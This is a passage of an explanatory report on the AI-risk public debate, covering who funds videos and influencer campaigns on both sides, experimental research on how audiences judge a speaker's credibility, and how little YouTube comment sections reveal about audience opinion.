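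Videos of this kind can be cheap. A fundraiser on Manifund asked for $55,000 to pay 100 creators for about 275 videos and projected 11–14 million views, or $3.90–$5 per thousand. The fundraiser estimated that traditional advertising costs $10–30 per thousand. These figures are projections, but donors evidently like the idea. Chen and Abramovitch write in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* that videos on AI safety have been among Manifund's most popular projects.

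Sponsors have disclosed most of this spending. The German physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder made a more serious allegation in a September 2026 video about an offer she had refused. By her account, as Huxiu relates it, a lobbying firm that would not name its client offered her a high fee to tell viewers that AI is about to destroy humanity. The firm had already written the script, chosen the papers she should cite and decided how frightened she should look. Her account suggests that scripted offers exist, but no funding has been traced to any particular group. Hossenfelder also said that people pay for optimistic technology videos in the same way, and that most such deals stay secret.

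### Who pays for the other side

The largest documented sums are for elections. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) used election filings to trace $125 million given to Leading the Future, an American super PAC that opposes regulation it thinks would hold back innovation. Super PACs are political committees that may accept unlimited donations and spend them on campaigning independently of candidates. The donors were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders.

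Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safety rules, opposes Leading the Future and has received $40 million from Anthropic. AI money therefore funds both sides of the argument over regulation, though the side that wants less regulation has more money. Because Anthropic is a leading AI company, its donation also makes it harder to portray safety campaigners as standing up to the industry.

Much of this money isn't spent on persuading people about AI. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the advertisements often don't mention AI. Leading the Future funded one that praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA", and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First Action's committees backed a Republican and a Democrat in Texas in much the same way. Someone who saw only these advertisements would learn nothing about AI risk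 and would have little reason to suspect that AI companies and investors were involved.

Build American AI, a non-profit offshoot of Leading the Future, campaigns directly on AI. In late 2025 it prepared a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign to promote federal rather than state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). The group does not have to report its donors and has said it holds $50 million in reserve, according to Ecarma's *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* (2026).

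In April 2026 a marketing agency called SM4 began offering lifestyle influencers $5,000 per video to talk about China and AI, using a brief from Build American AI. The journalist Taylor Lorenz broke the story in WIRED. According to *The Influence Machine*, the brief included sample scripts about China stealing American jobs, one of which ended with the speaker declaring support for "Team USA". The agency wanted creators with "left-of-center" audiences, especially women posting about lifestyle and family, and the campaign did not disclose its funding. The talking points also covered risks to data privacy and national security, according to International Business Times UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. In these accounts, the message is that America must beat China, a policy argument that makes slowing down look like surrender without needing to mention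 extinction.

The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) denounced the campaign as a way of "laundering" industry talking points. The Tech Oversight Project is itself a campaigning group. The title calls the network OpenAI-funded, but according to Koltai, the filings list Brockman and his wife as donors, not OpenAI.

The evidence for paid attacks on AI-risk advocates is more circumstantial. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (November 2026) concludes that more than 80 influencers on X "have likely been paid" to promote articles, most of which favoured the AI industry. Some of the articles defended selling Nvidia's chips to China, while others attacked "AI doomers" or accused Anthropic and OpenAI of being "woke".

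The author, Philip Dowdell, followed the shortened links in the influencers' posts. The links usually took readers to the article through an intermediate web address that recorded which creator and campaign had brought them there. Many of the final addresses named Urban Legend, a right-wing influencer marketing company, as the source of the traffic. An archived copy of the company's software from 2023 contained terms under which creators earn fees for clicks and sign-ups. One influencer who had shared more than a hundred of these links also invited followers to sign up with Urban Legend as paid influencers.

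This is good evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns, and fairly good evidence that it paid the people who took part, but it doesn't establish who hired the company. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI. The other links to industry groups are inferences from what the articles say and who wrote them. Radauskas (2026) therefore reported the findings as allegations in *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics*. Urban Legend declined to comment. Most of its campaigns had nothing to do with AI, and three of the articles on AI were cautious or pro-safety. Model Republic has ties to The Midas Project, a watchdog group that is a party to the wider dispute.

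Viewers often cannot tell on their own whether a post was paid for. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) examined influencers paid by political candidates and found that, in most cases, a viewer could discover the payment only by searching campaign finance reports. Even those reports often obscure the payment, because the money passes through middlemen. A post without a label may therefore be sincere or paid for, so critics can easily accuse its creator of taking money, and the creator will find the accusation hard to disprove.

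### Did the money create the worry?

David Sacks attributes the public's distrust of AI to a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which in Fortune's (2025) paraphrase is a $1 billion plot. He relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium and argues that much of their money comes from a small circle of donors. That concentration of funding is a reasonable concern, but it doesn't show that the public's distrust is artificial.

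The timing counts against Sacks's explanation. Americans' concern about AI, including about extinction, was already about as high in 2023 as in spring 2026, but the paid videos and creator programmes only began in 2025. Earlier donations may have contributed to this concern, since they helped build the organisations whose warnings made news in 2023. But money for existential-risk videos is a poor explanation for a backlash on TikTok and YouTube in which art, deepfakes and jobs all attract more viewers than extinction.

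For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 posts from X. He argues that accounts with ties to the AI industry, its political groups and the White House did much to spread the attacks on AI-risk advocates in September 2026. These ties don't prove that anyone was paid, and Johnston, who writes for Model Republic, chose the accounts by searching for those that promoted the attacks. He grants that AI safety groups have plenty of money and deserve scepticism too. He also found critics with no known connection to the industry, including some on the left who dismiss the warnings as industry hype.

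## How do viewers decide whether a speaker is credible?

Few people who watch a video about AI can check its argument, so many judge the speaker instead. They consider the speaker's credentials, manner and apparent motives, how well they feel they know the speaker, and sometimes whether earlier predictions came true. In experiments, speakers usually lose little credibility by openly taking a side or admitting uncertainty. They lose more when people find out late that somebody paid for the message, or that the speaker ignores their own advice. Most of these experiments used written text about climate change or consumer products, so they are an imperfect guide to how people judge videos about AI.

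### Credentials

The most relevant evidence from YouTube is about climate change. In *Audience engagement with climate change content on YouTube*, Aharonson, Christodoulou and colleagues (2026) studied 129 English-language videos that accepted the scientific consensus, drawn from the top 200 search results for "climate change" in March 2021. They sorted the presenters into scientists, politicians and other public figures. They labelled 2,580 comments by hand according to the commenter's stance on the consensus, then trained a program to classify the rest. The program distinguished positive from negative comments with 79% accuracy.

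The odds of a mostly positive response were more than four times as high for scientists' videos as for politicians' videos. For example, if half of the politicians' videos had received a mostly positive response, more than 80% of the scientists' videos would have.

Credentials may not explain why some videos were received better than others. A politician's video attracts that politician's opponents, who might never click on a lecture by a physicist. The comments also showed agreement with climate science, which isn't the same as trust in the presenter. Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Bill Gates were among the most common names in comments on the badly received videos, so some of the hostility was probably about famous people.

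Viewers judge the channel as well as the presenter. Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on threats to humanity's survival, showed articles and videos about extinction from AI to 500 American and Dutch people. Participants generally trusted mainstream media channels more than YouTube channels. A CNN clip featuring Stephen Hawking seemed especially effective, but a single clip can't show whether credentials or manner made the difference. One reader of the results credited Hawking's reputation as a genius with no obvious political side, while another credited the smooth delivery of the writer James Barrat.

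Knowing a lot about AI doesn't make someone trusted on it. CNBC and Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. A majority distrusted each of the nine, from 65% for Microsoft's Satya Nadella to 81% for Palantir's Alex Karp, according to TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* (August 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has warned about AI more than most of the others, was distrusted by 75%, slightly more than the roughly 70% who distrusted Sam Altman and Elon Musk.

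Amodei's warnings therefore don't seem to have made young Americans trust him more. But the survey came before his September call for a slower pace, and it asked about acting responsibly, which is different from telling the truth about a danger. All nine people it asked about lead technology companies, so the results can't show whether an academic or a campaigner would be trusted more.

### Independence and paid messages

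People learn over a lifetime how advertisers, salespeople and politicians try to influence them. They use this "persuasion knowledge" to discount messages they see as attempts to persuade them. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*, Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues (2020) divide this knowledge into recognising that a segment is advertising and understanding that somebody behind it wants to change the viewer's mind.

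Eisend and colleagues combined 61 papers on the effects of labelling content as paid for by a sponsor. The research covered television, blogs and other media, so some of it used video. On average, a label reduced credibility slightly, with a correlation of −0.13. If half the audience sees the label, that is a drop of about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's ratings vary).

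The timing of the label made a much bigger difference. When the label came after the content, the correlation was −0.42, which corresponds to a difference of nearly one standard deviation. When it came at other times, the correlation was close to zero. Studies with late labels may have differed in other ways too, so timing might not explain the whole gap. But the pattern makes sense, because people who have already enjoyed something as genuine can feel deceived when they learn it was an advertisement.

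Understanding the intention behind an advertisement made people think less of the brand, partly because they then resisted the message and found it less credible. Recognising that it was an advertisement did not have this effect by itself. *Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content in Blogs* (van Reijmersdal, Fransen and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments, with 118 and 134 participants, on how this resistance works. When a notice disclosed that a blog post was sponsored, readers came up with counterarguments and reacted with negative feelings.

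Nearly all of this research is about brands. Viewers might forgive a non-profit that pays for a video about extinction more easily than a brand, because it may have nothing to sell, or less easily, because it wants to change their politics rather than what they buy. The research supports telling viewers about a payment early. Someone who first reads about the payment in a newspaper is in much the same position as someone who sees a late label, although the experiments did not test exposés.

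Even speakers without sponsors face some suspicion. *Controversy matters*, a study of scientists who advocate, describes an earlier experiment in which people thought a climate scientist wanted to persuade them even when the scientist only reported recent findings. They suspected this more strongly when the scientist argued for a solution.

### Taking a side

Scientists may have little to lose by advocating openly if audiences suspect them of trying to persuade anyway. John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested this in the summer of 2014, in an experiment that one of the team describes in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. More than 1,200 American adults read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and a Facebook post promoting an interview about his work.

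*Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017) lists the six versions of the post that the team wrote. In three, Wilson discussed a recent finding, the risks of climate change, or the pros and cons of different policies. In the other three, he called for action in general, for limits on emissions from coal-fired power plants, or for more nuclear power plants. Only the call for nuclear power noticeably damaged his credibility. Supporting a specific policy can't be enough to cause that damage, since he also supported limits on coal. The more likely reason is that nuclear power is controversial, though the team tested only one controversial policy.

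Respondents never saw the interview, only a Facebook post, which is easy to skip. Wilson was also an older white man, which fits many people's idea of a scientist, and he said nothing openly partisan. Conservatives found him less credible whether or not he advocated, which suggests that political identity affected their judgement before he took a side. In a commentary published with the study, the climate scientist Simon Donner warned colleagues not to treat the result as permission to say anything they liked.

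A Dutch experiment found that advocacy slightly increased a scientist's credibility. In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) gave 996 people a text by an invented professor about replacing garden tiles with plants. In one version, he only explained the effects on the climate. In the other, he urged everyone to remove their tiles, mentioned that he had removed his own and admitted that the impact of climate policy is hard to calculate. His average credibility was above 5 out of 7 in both versions. The advocate's advantage was largest for sensitivity, while ratings for expertise and competence hardly differed.

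The advocate's text differed from the neutral professor's in several ways, so readers may have liked the personal story or the candour more than the advocacy. Garden plants are also among the least controversial topics in climate policy. Even so, people with little concern about climate change tended to rate the advocate lower than the professor, while very concerned people rated him higher. That split could be wider on a more divisive subject. The advocate also did not make more readers feel called to act.

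Protesting can damage a scientist's credibility more than explaining science to the public does. *Navigating the Credibility Risks of Environmental Scientists' Activism* reports two experiments in which people read profiles of climate scientists. In one, with 491 participants, a scientist who took part in conventional activism seemed slightly less competent and more hypocritical than one who explained science to the public, but was no less persuasive. In the other, with 636 participants, civil disobedience also reduced trust in the scientist's whole field. In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) expected scientists' protests to reduce public support for oil and gas drilling, but found no such effect among 2,856 Americans.

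These results suggest that AI-risk advocates should lose little credibility by calling for safety rules in general, since most Americans already want them. Demanding a halt to all work on superhuman AI is riskier. That demand is as specific as a call for nuclear power, and whether it would do similar damage probably depends on how controversial the audience finds it.

### What the speaker gives up or gains

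People are less likely to suspect bias when a speaker argues against self-interest. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966), in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*, gave participants an interview in which either a convicted criminal or a respected public official discussed the powers of the courts. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as the official when he argued for stronger ones.

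Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978), in *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change*, found a similar pattern with a speech in favour of protecting the environment. It was more persuasive when the speaker had a pro-business background or a pro-business audience, because people then thought him less biased. Both experiments used text.

When the head of an AI company warns about AI, the warning can raise his credibility with some viewers and lower it with others, depending on what they think he stands to gain. Viewers who think it could drive away customers may find it unusually convincing, because he seems to be speaking against his own interest. Viewers who take it for a sales pitch will see no sacrifice in it. A visible loss, such as shares that an employee gives up by resigning, is harder to explain as marketing.

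Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber used two large online surveys to study the credibility problem of advisers who don't follow their own advice, according to Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016). Attari explains in Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect* that participants read about attending a talk in which a leading climate researcher described how individual actions add up to a large effect on the environment. They then read one of 18 variations on the story.

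In *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility* (2016), participants found a climate researcher much less credible, and were less willing to save energy themselves, if the researcher had a large carbon footprint. The effect on credibility was similar for male and female researchers. The same team later found that a large footprint also reduced support for the policies the researcher recommended. The damage to credibility was much smaller if the researcher had since reduced their footprint. As in the experiments on self-interest, participants read about the speaker and did not watch a video.

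AI-risk advocates face similar suspicion. Viewers may wonder why someone who fears AI works at Anthropic or owns part of it. The comparison with a large carbon footprint isn't exact, because a climate scientist who flies constantly is ignoring the advice to fly less. An Anthropic employee who wants governments to slow every company at once can stay without contradicting that position, since it doesn't call for one company to stop alone. An employee who says nobody should build such systems has a harder time explaining the job.

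Attari would still take a smoker's advice to stop smoking if the argument was sound, because an outsider doesn't know what keeps the smoker from quitting. The surveys suggest that many people are less forgiving of speakers who don't follow their own advice.

### Manner and admitted uncertainty

Aharonson and colleagues also compared climate videos that assigned blame, described the effects of climate change or proposed solutions. The odds of a mostly positive response were more than seven times as high for videos about solutions as for those that assigned blame. One explanation, which they support with earlier research, is that aggressive language makes a speaker less credible. Another is that viewers come to the defense of whoever is blamed.

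If the climate result carries over to videos about AI risk, a presenter who offers a plausible remedy would get warmer comments than one who only names culprits. That would be a problem for many of these videos, which criticise the companies, and even 80,000 Hours isn't sure what viewers should do. The climate study did not measure whether anyone changed their mind, so warmer comments do not show that viewers believed the presenter.

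Confidence is another part of manner. An advocate may worry that admitting uncertainty looks like incompetence. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does with 5,780 people across five experiments, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In the first, participants read a short text containing a number, such as the number of unemployed people in the United Kingdom or of tigers in India. Some saw only the number. Others also saw a numerical range, or a sentence saying that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

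Across the four online experiments, admitting uncertainty reduced trust in the source by 0.12 standard deviations, about half the average effect of a sponsorship label. A vague sentence about the uncertainty reduced trust by 0.21, while a numerical range had almost no effect. Trust in the number itself fell further, by 0.55 with the sentence and 0.15 with the range, so people can doubt a figure without thinking much less of whoever produced it.

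In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website saw one of three versions of a real article about unemployment. Adding a range of 3.7% to 4.1% made the rate of 3.9% seem less certain, but did not measurably reduce trust in the figure or in the statisticians. In an online experiment on migration figures, people's views on immigration did not affect how they reacted to the uncertainty.

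These results suggest that Geoffrey Hinton loses little credibility by giving his estimate of extinction risk as a range, and probably less than he would by saying that nobody knows. But the experiments used text about measured facts. His estimate is a judgement about something that has never happened, and a sceptic may take even a wide range as false precision.

### Familiarity and the case of Hank Green

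Regular viewers can form a parasocial relationship with a host, a one-sided bond in which they feel they know someone who has never heard of them. This could affect the host's credibility because people tend to trust those close to them. Real Good Center's *The Messenger Is The Message* (2015) describes research on global warming in which people found family and friends more credible than well-known figures. A YouTuber can be both a celebrity and something like a friend, so it is unclear from this research how much viewers trust a familiar host.

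Hank Green, who has built a large following by explaining science on YouTube, shows how familiarity can work for and against a speaker. In 2025 he spent about an hour interviewing Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then presented *We've Lost Control of AI*, a SciShow episode that ControlAI paid for.

In *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025), the blogger behind fromjason.xyz describes watching both in disbelief. Writing to Green's fans, the blogger calls him "the internet's favorite rational science nerd" and accuses him of gushing over Soares and spreading a story that helps big technology companies. The blogger worries in particular that licensing could kill off free, open-source AI models.

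The blogger also objects that most sponsors pay for a short advertisement inside a video on another subject, but in the SciShow episode "the video itself is the advertisement". Another complaint is that Green read out the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement almost word for word but left out "extinction". The blogger suggests that Green may have wanted to spare viewers anxiety, to keep them just worried enough to visit ControlAI's website, or to avoid embarrassment.

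The complaint about sponsorship is strong. A sponsor with a political aim paid for an episode about that aim, and Green directed viewers to the sponsor at the end. In Eisend and colleagues' terms, viewers had good reason to recognise advertising and understand its purpose. The missing word, "extinction", matters too, because viewers couldn't judge the statement properly without knowing that was its subject. But leaving the word out made the warning milder, which someone trying to frighten people would be unlikely to do.

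The rest of the case is weaker. The blogger concedes that Green kept asking questions that Soares didn't seem to like or have an answer for, which is hard to reconcile with gushing. The essay also disputes Green's remark that Nobel Prize winners signed the statement, but Hinton and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both signed it in 2023 and won Nobel Prizes the following year. Licences might well favour the companies, but that is an objection to a policy, and it doesn't show that Green or ControlAI works for the industry or that the danger is imaginary.

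The blogger doesn't claim to know whether Green understands whose interests he is serving, and might have attributed the Soares interview to poor preparation. Much of the essay reads as disappointment that Green wasn't more sceptical. Van Sebille and colleagues cite research that fits this reaction. Trust in scientists fell when they adopted a persuasive tone, because people had expected them to inform. It did not fall when the scientists were open about their motives. Viewers have stronger expectations of a familiar host than of a stranger, so a familiar host can disappoint them more.

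Green said in a press statement, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, that he wants viewers to understand a powerful technology by hearing a variety of views on it. He pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel, with guests including critics of AI companies' hype, Senator Bernie Sanders and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He leans towards the view that "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he added that he is a very optimistic person.

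The reply is a good answer to the charge that he is pushing one agenda, at least across his work as a whole. It is a weaker defense of the sponsored episode, because someone who watched only that episode didn't see the variety. Sympathetic viewers can take his doubts about extinction as a sign that he is fair-minded enough to present a view he doesn't share, but suspicious viewers can conclude that he took money to promote a fear he considers silly.

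### When predictions change

Viewers can later check a speaker's predictions, and confidence helps a speaker until people discover a mistake. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007), participants read an account of a trial and judged the witnesses. At first, they found a confident witness more credible than a hesitant one. After learning that both had got something wrong, they preferred the witness who had been unsure about that point.

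The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has a record that people can read in two ways. Its scenario, published in April 2025, has AI take over AI research in 2027. Later that year, the authors said that progress was slower than in the scenario and moved their forecasts later. By their next-to-last update, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029.

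In November 2026 the group reversed direction. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reported that all the authors now thought such AI would probably arrive in 2027 after all, unless people deliberately slowed development substantially. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

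A supporter can call this honest updating. The authors published their forecasts, admitted that the world was moving more slowly than their story, and changed their minds again in response to new evidence. A forecaster who revised nothing during two years of rapid change would deserve less trust. A critic can answer that forecasts are of little use when their dates shift by years within months, and that the predicted disaster always stays close enough to be frightening.

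One way to test these readings is to check whether the forecasts keep moving in the same direction. Forecasters who use their evidence well can't know in advance whether their next revision will be earlier or later, because if they could, they should already have made it. A group that postponed the same event every year would fail this test. The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both earlier and later, which counts against the comparison with prophets who keep postponing the end of the world. But a handful of revisions is too few to show that the forecasts are good, and a forecaster who was merely guessing could also move back and forth.

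The end of 2027 will be a better test, though not a decisive one, since a "likely" event can still fail to happen. Most viewers will probably judge more simply, because millions of people have seen a film about *AI 2027* and far fewer will have followed the updates. If the year passes without AI taking over AI research, the title alone may discredit the authors. If AI does take over the research on time, they will gain credibility, which may extend to their warning about extinction. It should extend only partly, because someone can be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about whether people will lose control of it.

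## Do comment sections show what the audience thinks?

Comments show what some viewers admire or object to, but not how many others agree. About 99% of the people who watched the best-documented film on AI risk wrote nothing, and people who comment online differ from those who stay silent. In experiments, abusive comments made readers trust a scientist slightly less, though there is little evidence that they changed readers' beliefs about the science. Nobody appears to have published a peer-reviewed study of the comments on AI-risk videos, so most of the evidence comes from research on other subjects.

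### The comments on *AI 2027*

The most detailed figures are for 80,000 Hours' film retelling the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*, Chana Messinger (2025) reports about 35,000 comments and 363,413 likes on 8.9 million views.

At most 35,000 people wrote those comments, which is 0.4% of the audience if each of the 8.9 million views came from a different person. Some people watched more than once, so the maximum share is somewhat higher. It would be 0.8% if everyone watched twice. But there were fewer than 35,000 commenters, because many post more than once. YouTube also includes replies in its total, so two people who argue for twenty messages add twenty comments.

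Likes are a bit more informative than comments because more people click a button than write a sentence. Of those who voted on the film, 97.3% liked it, which implies about 10,000 dislikes. But votes amount to only 4.2% of views, and the viewers who didn't vote were probably less enthusiastic. The average viewer watched less than a third of the film, and someone who finds a video silly after two minutes usually leaves without clicking dislike.

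YouTube also tries to show a video to people who will enjoy it. Messinger notes that, over time, a growing share of the people who were offered the film clicked on it. She infers that YouTube had found an audience that liked it even more than the first viewers, many of whom came from the 80,000 Hours newsletter. The 97.3% is therefore good evidence that the film pleased viewers whom YouTube chose and who cared enough to vote, but very weak evidence of what the general public thinks. The film's reception looks even more favorable to ordinary viewers, because YouTube shows them the number of likes but hides the dislikes.

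A like doesn't show that the viewer believes AI will kill everyone, because they may have liked only how the video was made or presented. The favourable comments mostly praised the production and the presenter, and some people guessed that he was AI-generated because he seemed too perfect.

The complaints are more useful, and anyone planning a second film would want to know about them. Some commenters objected to the claim, calling the film too speculative or too credulous about language models, which they saw as mere "prediction tools". Others accused the makers of fear-mongering, which is partly an objection to the speaker. Still others disliked how the film framed the race between the United States and China, which bears on policy.

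Messinger's list does not show how many people complained of fear-mongering, because she picked examples and did not count the complaints. The same comment about the lighting appears under both of the channel's films.

The response to the second film, about Elon Musk's chatbot, shows how easy it is to read too much into a comment section. Some commenters thought the film was too soft on Musk and others too hard. Messinger takes this balance as a sign that the team got the nuance right. That may be so, but two small groups with strong feelings about Musk would produce the same balance whatever other viewers thought.

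No one reads all 35,000 comments, which would take 97 hours at ten seconds each. YouTube shows "top" comments first by default, and these then collect more likes and replies, partly because people see them first. The first thirty comments are less than 0.1% of the total and are not a random sample. Channel owners can also remove comments. Some comments may come from automated accounts, or from one person with several accounts, and outsiders can't reliably count them. Even Messinger, who had the statistics, was surprised that the comment rate was low, because it had felt like "a huge number of comments".

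### Who comments and who stays silent

The psychologist Jay Van Bavel writes in *Are a few people ruining the internet for the rest of us?* (2025) that 10% of users produce roughly 97% of political tweets. *The Tip of the Iceberg*, a preprint by Lisa Oswald and colleagues, calls the gap between the few who write and the many who only read a consistent finding across platforms, periods and cultures.

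The most active users in comment sections are not typical of everyone else. If they were, their small number would not matter, since a good poll needs only about a thousand people. Max Planck Society's *Online discussions* describes a field experiment on Reddit in which Oswald and two colleagues studied who joins in and who stays silent. The most prolific participants tended to be men with a strong interest in politics, according to the German science news service idw. Paying people to take part broadened the discussion but only moderately reduced the inequality in participation, so a lack of incentive does not fully explain why most people stayed silent.

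Hostile users are also unusual offline. Bor, Marie and colleagues (2026), in *Social media users experience more political hostility*, surveyed 15,202 people in 30 countries. In every country, people who were hostile online were also hostile offline, and they cared more about gaining status. Earlier work by two members of the team, with 8,434 participants, found little support for the popular idea that the internet turns pleasant people nasty. Online discussions seem worse than offline ones partly because many more people see what a hostile person writes than hear what he says in person.

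A person may also comment because a finding threatens a group they belong to. *Social Identity Threat Motivates Science-Discrediting Online Comments* (2015) offers this as one explanation for the fierce opposition to some research. If it applies to AI, a film predicting the end of programming as a career would attract angry programmers in particular, and their comments would be a poor guide to what nurses or builders thought of it.

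The date of a comment matters too. Hebbelstrup Rye Rasmussen and Petersen (2023) found in *The event-driven nature of online political hostility* that events outside the platform drove all the major shifts in political hostility on Twitter during the 2020 American election year. Comments under AI-risk videos could likewise turn nastier one month because of something in the news, even if viewers think no worse of the videos.

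A few very active accounts can make an opinion look popular. *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (University of Bath, 2026) traced discussion on X of mass deportations from the United Kingdom back to a handful of fringe far-right accounts in November 2024. People could misjudge the popularity of opinions in the AI dispute in the same way. Johnston's collection of attacks on AI-risk advocates helps show who spread them, but it can't show how many people agreed.

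Comments are much better evidence of how people argue than of what the audience thinks. *Contested science communication* (2025), an analysis of newspaper articles and the comments below them, found that some commenters on vaccines accepted parts of the science but portrayed the scientist badly and gave that as the reason to reject the science. Showing that people reason this way doesn't require a representative sample, but a pollster could survey one to find out how common it is.

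The most closely related study of AI videos, *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (2025), compared the videos' keywords with their numbers of views, likes and comments. Controversial and ethical subjects, such as AI art and unregulated technology, attracted many comments. This suggests that a large number of comments often means people disagree, and that a video everyone quietly accepted might get few.

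### What hostile comments do to readers

In the best-known experiment, Anderson, Brossard and colleagues (*The "Nasty Effect"*, 2014) worked with a science writer to produce a balanced news story about the benefits and risks of nanotechnology, which most Americans knew little about. More than 1,000 people read it, according to WFDD's *Nasty Effect*. Some saw civil reader comments below the story, and others saw comments with name-calling.

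Rude comments made readers who already opposed nanotechnology think it riskier and those who already supported it think it less risky. They also widened the gap between more and less religious readers. People often wrongly cite the result as proof that rude comments frighten readers. Knight Science Journalism complained at the time that early accounts did not make clear whether readers became more afraid or less.

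Few people have studied extinction from AI, as with nanotechnology, so a quarrel in the comments below a video might similarly drive worried and dismissive viewers further apart. But *Gibt es den "Nasty Effect"?* (2020) ("Is there a 'nasty effect'?"), a replication at the University of Zurich, found no such effect for nanotechnology. It did find one for nuclear power, and that effect depended on people's prior attitude. The replication had only 162 participants, divided between the two technologies, and could easily have missed a small effect, so it is a reason for caution about the original result but does not refute it.

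Later experiments measured trust in the speaker. In one, 1,246 German internet users saw two social media posts by fictional scientists promoting interviews about their work. About half also saw abusive comments mocking the scientists' credentials and looks. Trust in the scientists averaged 3.39 out of 5 among people who saw the abuse and 3.65 among those who did not, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The drop was larger among people who already resented academic elites.

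The abuse did not reduce trust in scientists in general. Overall, it also did not affect whether people accepted one of the scientists' claims, that rising carbon dioxide levels threaten human nutrition. This is encouraging for anyone who wants viewers to judge the claim and the speaker separately. But it was a weak test, because participants saw the claim later, in the questionnaire, and the abuse was not about that claim. By contrast, commenters on a video about AI usually attack the speaker and the argument together.

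In another experiment on science and user comments, attacks on researchers' motives lowered their perceived integrity more than other criticism did, but did not affect their perceived expertise. By the same logic, a comment pointing out that Evan Hubinger works for Anthropic would make him seem less honest but no less knowledgeable.

These experiments used text, and evidence from video is scarce. Till, Niederkrotenthaler and Naderer (2025), in *Effects of a Video of Science Rejection by a Social Media Influencer*, randomly assigned 470 adults to five groups. Four groups watched a real YouTube clip in which a German influencer calls science a lie. One of these groups saw no comments, and the other three read eight comments, four of which supported the influencer. The other four attacked him personally, corrected his facts or did some of each, depending on the group. The fifth group watched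 a different young man explain how to shine shoes.

| What participants saw | Average trust in the influencer (1–5) |
| --- | --- |
| Shoe-shining video | 3.98 |
| Anti-science video, no comments | 1.64 |
| With factual criticism | 1.47 |
| With personal attacks | 1.45 |
| With both kinds of criticism | 1.37 |

The differences among the four anti-science groups were too small to distinguish from chance. However, the participants were very interested in science and already rated the influencer near the bottom of the scale, so there was little room for comments to make him look worse. The result therefore doesn't show that comments never matter on YouTube. Ratings of an AI-risk advocate whom viewers half trust could fall much further.

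The critics' own credibility did depend on how they argued. Participants rated the factual comments 3.28 out of 5 for trustworthiness and the personal attacks 2.78. Someone answering or defending an advocate would therefore do better to use facts, at least with an audience like this.

Politeness may matter less for persuading people. Schmid and Werner (2023) ran four experiments with 3,226 Americans on disputes about vaccination and genetically modified food (*Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism*). Hostility had only trivial to small effects on how persuasive either side was.

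Comments are also only one of the things that influence viewers. *How Heuristic Credibility Cues Shape Perceived Credibility on Social Media* (Cao, Hashim and Abdul Rahman, 2026) combined 18 experiments, with 14,188 participants, on how people judge a post by cues such as a verified account or a large number of likes. On average, these cues made posts seem more credible by about 0.3 standard deviations. Authoritative sources had a larger effect than other kinds of source, while the effect of likes, shares and comments varied by type. Students were more easily influenced than other people, so experiments on students may overstate the effect on real platforms.

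### Why quarrels travel

A hostile comment affects only the people who see it, so it matters which posts people share. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) examined more than half a million tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional word that was both moral and emotional, such as "shame" or "evil", was associated with about 20% more retweets.

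That result is a disputed correlation. Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks*, tested how well the theory predicts new data and found that it did no better than a deliberately absurd theory that the letters X, Y and Z make tweets spread. Moral language may still help posts spread, but the 20% figure shouldn't be treated as a general rule.

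Mentioning the opposing side seems to have a stronger effect. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) analysed 2.7 million Facebook posts and tweets by American news organisations and members of Congress. Each additional word about the opposing political side raised the odds that people would share a post by 67%, and people reacted to such posts with more anger. "Doomer" and "tech bro" could well have the same effect in arguments about AI, although the research covered only Democrats and Republicans, liberals and conservatives.

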